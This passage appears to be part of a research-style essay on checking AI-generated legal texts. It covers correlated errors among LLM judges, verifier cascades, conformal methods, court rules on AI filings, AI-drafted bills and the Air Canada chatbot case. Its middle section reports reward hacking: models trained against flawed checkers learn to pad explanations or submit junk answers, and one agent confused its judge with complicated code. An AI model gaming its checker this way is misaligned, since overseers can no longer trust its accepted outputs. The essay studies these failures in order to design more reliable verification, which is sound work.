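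*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on entailment, which judges of plain-language rewrites also have to assess. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli chose many sentences on which people also disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

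More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Whether this overlap is low depends on how often the models erred. For example, two judges that each err independently 20% of the time would share about 11% of their combined errors.

Shared training data is one plausible cause of shared errors, but the source text can also cause them. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On 429 of a million test inputs, at least two programs failed, compared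 with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear deadline in a statute could mislead several judges in the same way. Judges can also err together when they rely on the same evidence, as when four judges trusted the same incomplete record of obsolete standards.

Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs to 131 when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote. But each further checker helps less, because the errors that survive the first checks are the ones most likely to fool the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates this effect for a chain of checkers with a correlation of 0.3, assuming that half of the outputs are wrong and that each checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones and all of the right ones. After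 five checkers, 4.7% of the accepted outputs are wrong, about 20 times the 0.2% expected if the checkers were independent. If some errors fool every available checker, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can't fall below a certain level, however long the chain.

Adding judges can make acceptance weaker evidence that an answer is right if the judges decide by majority. Iyengar compared one judge with the majority of nine judge calls on mathematics problems. The majority accepted more right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), and the ratio of wrong to right acceptance rates, m / (1 − f), rose. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models on the panel, and a majority vote makes acceptance of such answers almost certain. On a set of difficult science questions, however, nine calls improved the result.

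Choosing a judge from another company is a weak safeguard. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, pairing different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than whether the families differed. A different kind of check should help more than another judge. For example, a program that compares every number with the source is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model.

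Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For the reporting clause, one could ask two judges separately whether a rewrite requires operators to report harmless incidents and whether it permits them not to. It can't do both, so if both judges say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The test misses shared errors that don't produce contradictory answers. For example, both judges might say that the rewrite requires these reports and doesn't permit operators to omit them, when it actually exempts harmless incidents.

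### Training a producer against its checker

Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that a checker accepts. If the checker is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A small model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. Training the model using this program as the checker raised its true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, where 1 is perfect.

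The team then trained the model against a checker that tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. This rule did not penalize extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it named eight features when three were enough. The flawed checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.667. A summary checker that measures only coverage would encourage the same padding.

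A flawed language-model judge still ranked good explanations above bad ones in this test, and the model trained against it did about as well as one trained against the exact checker. Random errors in the checker mostly weakened the training without steering the model towards a trick for passing the check.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaw in a judge a model exploits first. Their judges sometimes accepted junk, such as a lone "{", as the answer to a mathematics problem. A model can learn a trick only if it tries it and the judge rewards it, so the team multiplied how often the model produced each kind of junk by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the kind of junk with the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The team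 had taught the model to produce some junk, which it otherwise almost never did. The model exploited flaws only on hard problems, where a junk answer was often the only one that earned a reward.

Even without such tricks, training makes acceptance less informative. Suppose that half of a model's outputs are wrong and the checker accepts 10% of those. If training corrects every error the checker can detect, only 5% of the outputs are still wrong, but the checker accepts all of them. With f = 0.05, r is 0.05 / 0.9525, or 5.2%. Using the old value of m would give an estimate of 0.6%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that training on a checker's verdicts generally leaves some errors that the checker misses, although learning to avoid detectable errors may also reduce the others.

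A publisher that never trains a model can cause the same problem by rewriting its prompt until more outputs pass. It is safer to base the final decision on a checker that was kept out of both training and prompt design. Fixing a checker's flaws once they are noticed also helps. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code that confused the judge, and adding a style check stopped this behavior.

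### A bound on average error

Conformal methods accept that the checker is fallible and adjust its strictness to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied them to language models by removing uncertain claims from an answer. Suppose a publisher wants at least 90% of its summaries to contain no false claim:

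1. A lawyer marks every false claim in 99 existing summaries.
2. A model gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each summary, a program finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims.
4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs and takes the 90th smallest.
5. In each new summary, it deletes every claim that scores below that cut-off.

If the new summary is of the same kind as the other 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 cut-offs, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 is at least 90%. In general, for n examples and an allowed error rate α, the rule uses the cut-off in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, but the program deletes more if they are poor.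 Mohri and Hashimoto reached 80–90% correctness on question answering and mathematics while keeping most of the original text.

A limit of one faulty summary in ten is too loose for most legal uses. A stricter limit requires more examples, because the position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ cannot exceed n, the number of examples. For a limit of one in a thousand, the lawyer would have to mark at least 999 summaries.

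The bound also covers only false claims, not omissions. If the model assigns low confidence to the exception in the reporting clause, the program may delete the exception.

The 90% is an average over documents and over possible sets of examples. If one document in 20 contains a retroactive amendment and the system gets all of those wrong, it can still reach 90% by getting about 95% of the others right. Someone who reads a summary of a retroactive amendment then has a faulty text, even though the guarantee holds. Soundness, by contrast, covers every document, including unusual ones.

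The average holds only while new documents resemble the calibration examples. A new model, a different area of law or a change in drafting style can invalidate it, and so can retrying until a summary passes some other check. A publisher can calibrate separately for each area, such as tax law or traffic law, if it has enough marked examples of each. Each average then covers only one area, but the method still cannot guarantee the result for a particular document, because it always needs other documents to calibrate on.

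## Human review and the legal standing of derived texts

Even with a well-calibrated checker, people have to decide what to do with the texts it rejects and resolve the questions it leaves open, such as which of two subsections an amendment changes. When an accepted text turns out to be wrong, someone bears the loss, and a court then has to decide which text has legal force and sometimes who pays.

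### A law that disappeared from the US Code

In 1916, Congress allowed national banks in places with no more than 5,000 inhabitants to sell insurance. The United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject, included the provision as section 92 of Title 12 from its first edition in 1926. The 1952 edition and later ones left it out, with a note indicating that Congress had repealed it in 1918.

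Congress and the bank regulators nevertheless treated the section as law, and Congress amended it in 1982. In 1986, a regulator allowed the United States National Bank of Oregon to sell insurance nationwide from its branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of 489 people. Associations of insurance agents sued, arguing that section 92 allowed sales only to local customers. Neither side claimed that Congress had repealed the section, but the court of appeals raised the question itself and decided that Congress had. The U.S. Supreme Court (1993) unanimously reversed that decision in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America*.

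The case depended on the placement of quotation marks in the 1916 act. The act amended section 5202 of the Revised Statutes, an older compilation, "to read as follows". Section 5202 limited how much a national bank could owe. The new text began with an opening quotation mark, and the closing one came only after the insurance provision, so a literal reading made that provision part of section 5202. In 1918, Congress replaced section 5202 with a version that contained only the debt limit. On the literal reading, this would have deleted everything else in the section, including the insurance provision.

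The Court concluded that whoever prepared the 1916 act had put the quotation marks in the wrong place. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on other evidence in the act:

- The act restated section 13 of the Federal Reserve Act in full. The 1913 version of section 13 had itself contained the instruction to amend section 5202, so Congress was apparently copying old text, not making a new amendment.
- The act's title mentioned only the Federal Reserve Act.
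- The paragraph before the insurance provision referred to "this Act", which had to mean the Federal Reserve Act.

The insurance provision therefore belonged to section 13, which the 1918 act did not change. It was still in force 41 years after the Code dropped it.

A program that applied both acts exactly as printed would have made the same mistake as the Code's editors. The result would have passed the match check, the frame condition and the reversal test. Silber's principle of applying amendments exactly as written produces the wrong law here because the slip was in the authoritative text.

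Earlier inquiries had not settled the question. A House committee heard conflicting testimony in 1957 and took no action. Congressional staff studied it again in the 1960s and sided with the Code's editors. By 1992, two federal appeals courts disagreed about it.

### Prima facie evidence and positive law

The Court could look beyond the Code's text because 1 U.S.C. § 204 normally makes the Code only *prima facie* evidence of the law. A court accepts the Code's text unless someone shows that it differs from what Congress enacted. The enacted text is in the Statutes at Large, the official collection of acts as Congress passed them. If Congress has enacted a title of the Code as *positive law*, however, that title's own wording is the legal evidence.

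The consolidated version is therefore the law in some titles of the Code and only a guide to the law in others. The Court gives Title 11, on bankruptcy, as an example of the first kind and Title 12, on banks, as an example of the second.

| | Title 11 | Title 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has Congress enacted the Code's text? | Yes | No |
| Standing in court | Legal evidence of the law | Prima facie evidence |
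| Text that prevails in a conflict | The Code | The Statutes at Large |
| Effect of an editor's mistake | If Congress enacts it, the mistake is in the law | The law stays the same, but readers may not know it |

Readers can consult a single text when it has been enacted as positive law, but a mistake in preparing it can change people's rights. A mistake in a text that is only prima facie evidence of the law changes nobody's rights, but a careful reader has to trace each section back through the original acts. Congress once enacted a single positive-law text for all federal statutes, the Revised Statutes of 1874, which re-enacted those then in effect and repealed the earlier ones. An updated edition followed in 1878, but Congress did not enact it as positive law.

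The difference determines which source a checker should use. A summary of Title 12 could have matched the 1988 Code perfectly and still left out a law that was in force. A provenance record should therefore include the source's legal standing as well as its date and hash.

### When an organization misstates its own rules

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after his trip, but linked to a page that contradicted this, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. He bought a ticket at the regular price, and the airline later refused the refund.

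Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for both.

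The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

Linking to the authoritative text did not protect the airline. Checking the chatbot's answer against the linked page would probably have caught the error, because the two contradicted each other on the point Moffatt asked about. Because the airline lost for failing to take reasonable care, an organization that checks every answer would have a better defense, though it could still lose.

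Air Canada had written both the rule and the chatbot, so it could honor the chatbot's wrong answer. A website that misstates a statute cannot change the statute, so an operator who misses a deadline because of the error can at most try to recover the loss from whoever ran the site.

### AI-drafted bills in the House

In August 2026, Politico reported that AI-drafted bills were straining the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn the proposals of members of Congress into statutory text. One person who has advised the office told Politico that its staff spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to draft it from scratch. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* is the fullest summary of the report.

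This is one anonymous person's estimate, although Politico interviewed eight current and former officials. The office's own figures show only a modest increase so far, with requests up 5.7% over the first 13 months of the current Congress compared with the same period of the previous one. Politico's larger figure, 72%, covers only the first 60 days. Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March that he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

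Fixing an AI draft of a bill can plausibly take longer than writing one, because a new bill has no source text to compare it with. The draft has to match what the member of Congress wants, and the member may not have decided yet. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices before he wrote anything. An AI draft already contains those choices, such as making a benefit a tax credit instead of a deduction, so the reviewer has to notice each one and ask whether anyone intended it.

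Other errors in the Politico story are easier to check. A program can look up every reference to an existing statute. If a bill defines "state" as the 50 states, a short list of test cases would show that it leaves out Washington, DC and tribal nations.

Experienced reviewers are also scarce. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) reports that his office had grown from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73, while their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. The experts in each area of law train the newcomers, so hiring at first takes time away from drafting and review. To save time, the office now offers a "formatting only" track with no legal review. This makes sense for text that a competent lawyer has already checked, but a chatbot's draft could go through it too.

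Nobody knows how many legislative drafts come from chatbots. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulations limit this use of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives no official count, but mentions a Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote.

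### When reviewing a draft saves time

AI did no better with summaries of bills, which do have a source. The Congressional Research Service, which writes these summaries for Congress, tested AI to reduce its backlog. In June 2026, its director told a House committee that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Those standards may cover more than accuracy, so the summaries that failed weren't necessarily false.

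A simple calculation shows why the share of usable drafts matters so much. Let w be the time a person needs to write a text, c the time to review a draft, and a the share of drafts that are usable. If the person starts again whenever a draft is unusable, the average time per text is

c + (1 − a)w

Reviewing AI drafts, and rewriting those that fail, takes less time on average than writing from scratch only if c < aw, where c is the review time per draft, a is the share of drafts that are usable, and w is the time to write the text from scratch. For a summary that takes two hours to write, review must take less than 3.6 minutes if 3% of drafts are usable, or less than 96 minutes if 80% are. Reviewers can often save time by repairing a draft instead of discarding it, but a reviewer who spends an hour looking for errors and then starts again has lost that hour.

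### How reliable reviewers are

Reviewers also miss things. When three pharmacists checked rewritten guidelines for injections, only one of the three noticed the problem in 65% of cases.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarizes several experiments with people. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw a single step of an argument and decided whether it was valid. The judges flagged some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, explanations by a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Critiques written by a model, however, helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A list of possible errors may therefore help a reviewer more than the model's defense of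 its text.

Their own contribution is a theory of when a fallible person can safely accept a model's claim. The person asks for details and checks them one at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Suppose that a false claim passes each check with probability at most q, whatever happened in the earlier checks, and that a true claim passes with probability at least p. Both figures include the reviewer's own mistakes. After k checks:

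- a false claim has passed them all with probability at most qᵏ;
- a true claim has passed them all with probability at least pᵏ.

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.98, three checks let through at most 0.8% of false claims and accept at least 94% of true ones. Ten checks let through almost no false claims, but may reject up to 18% of true ones. Extra checks also tire the reviewer, which makes each check less reliable.

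Several small checks can work better than one large check. In an example with assumed levels of difficulty, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication met both error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort did not. The study had no human participants, so these reliability figures are assumptions.

The method works only if each check has a known chance of exposing an error. For a statute, that chance can be very small. Spot checks can reveal that a text is full of errors, but they are a poor way to find a single one. If one provision out of 50 is wrong, a reviewer who picks a provision at random misses the error 98% of the time. If the same provision can be picked more than once, the reviewer would need 149 random checks to bring the risk of missing the error below 5%, while reading every provision once takes only 50.

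### Court rules on verification

Courts are beginning to require human review. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to review any filing prepared with generative AI and verify its cited authorities, quotations and citations, according to Hobbs and Hinson. A year earlier, the Bankruptcy Appellate Panel of the Tenth Circuit, a separate body, said in an order that generative AI tools do not provide the guarantees of accuracy that legal writing requires.

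Other courts have drafted broader rules. The Fifth Circuit's 2023 proposal, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, would have required filers who used AI to certify that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy, including the legal analysis. A rule published by California's Santa Clara County Superior Court also mentions completeness, which matters because a brief can mislead by leaving out a case.

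Programs can do much of the checking that the Tenth Circuit's proposal covers, perhaps more reliably than a tired lawyer. A certificate makes someone accountable for the checks that still require a human reader, but it doesn't show how carefully that person read.

### Reading everything or only what is left

The House's Comparative Print Suite already reduces how much people need to read. It shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, as The Next Web explains. A person can then read the changes and deal with the errors.

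Reviewing only the changes can save a lot of reading. According to Burke, the 2025 defense authorization bill had 1,008 pages when it left committee and 1,484 when the House passed it, after 338 amendments. Someone who knew the committee's version could read only the amendments if a program had confirmed that the rest was unchanged.

Reading only the differences has two weaknesses. Any error in the earlier version stays, since nobody looks at it again. An amendment can also change the meaning of words it doesn't touch. If a legislature redefines "incident" in section 2, the unchanged reporting clause in section 4 covers different events. The program should also show the reviewer every provision that uses a changed term or refers to a changed section.

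A plain-language rewrite changes nearly every sentence, so this method saves little. The alternative is to give people only the items that a checker could not decide. Hobbs and Hinson report figures for a similar system, which passes undecided claims to a third model instead of a person. The first two models settled 5,911 of 29,320 claims and got 98.7% of those right. A person in the third model's place would still have had to read about 80% of the claims, and 74 wrong verdicts would have gone through unread. The team had tuned the system for accuracy, so a looser setting would leave less to read but probably let more errors through.

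Sending more items to human reviewers is not always safer. Hobbs and Hinson point out that each false alarm takes an expert's time and leads people to ignore the checker. An office can test whether its reviewers are ignoring the checker by planting a few known errors among the items and counting how many they catch.
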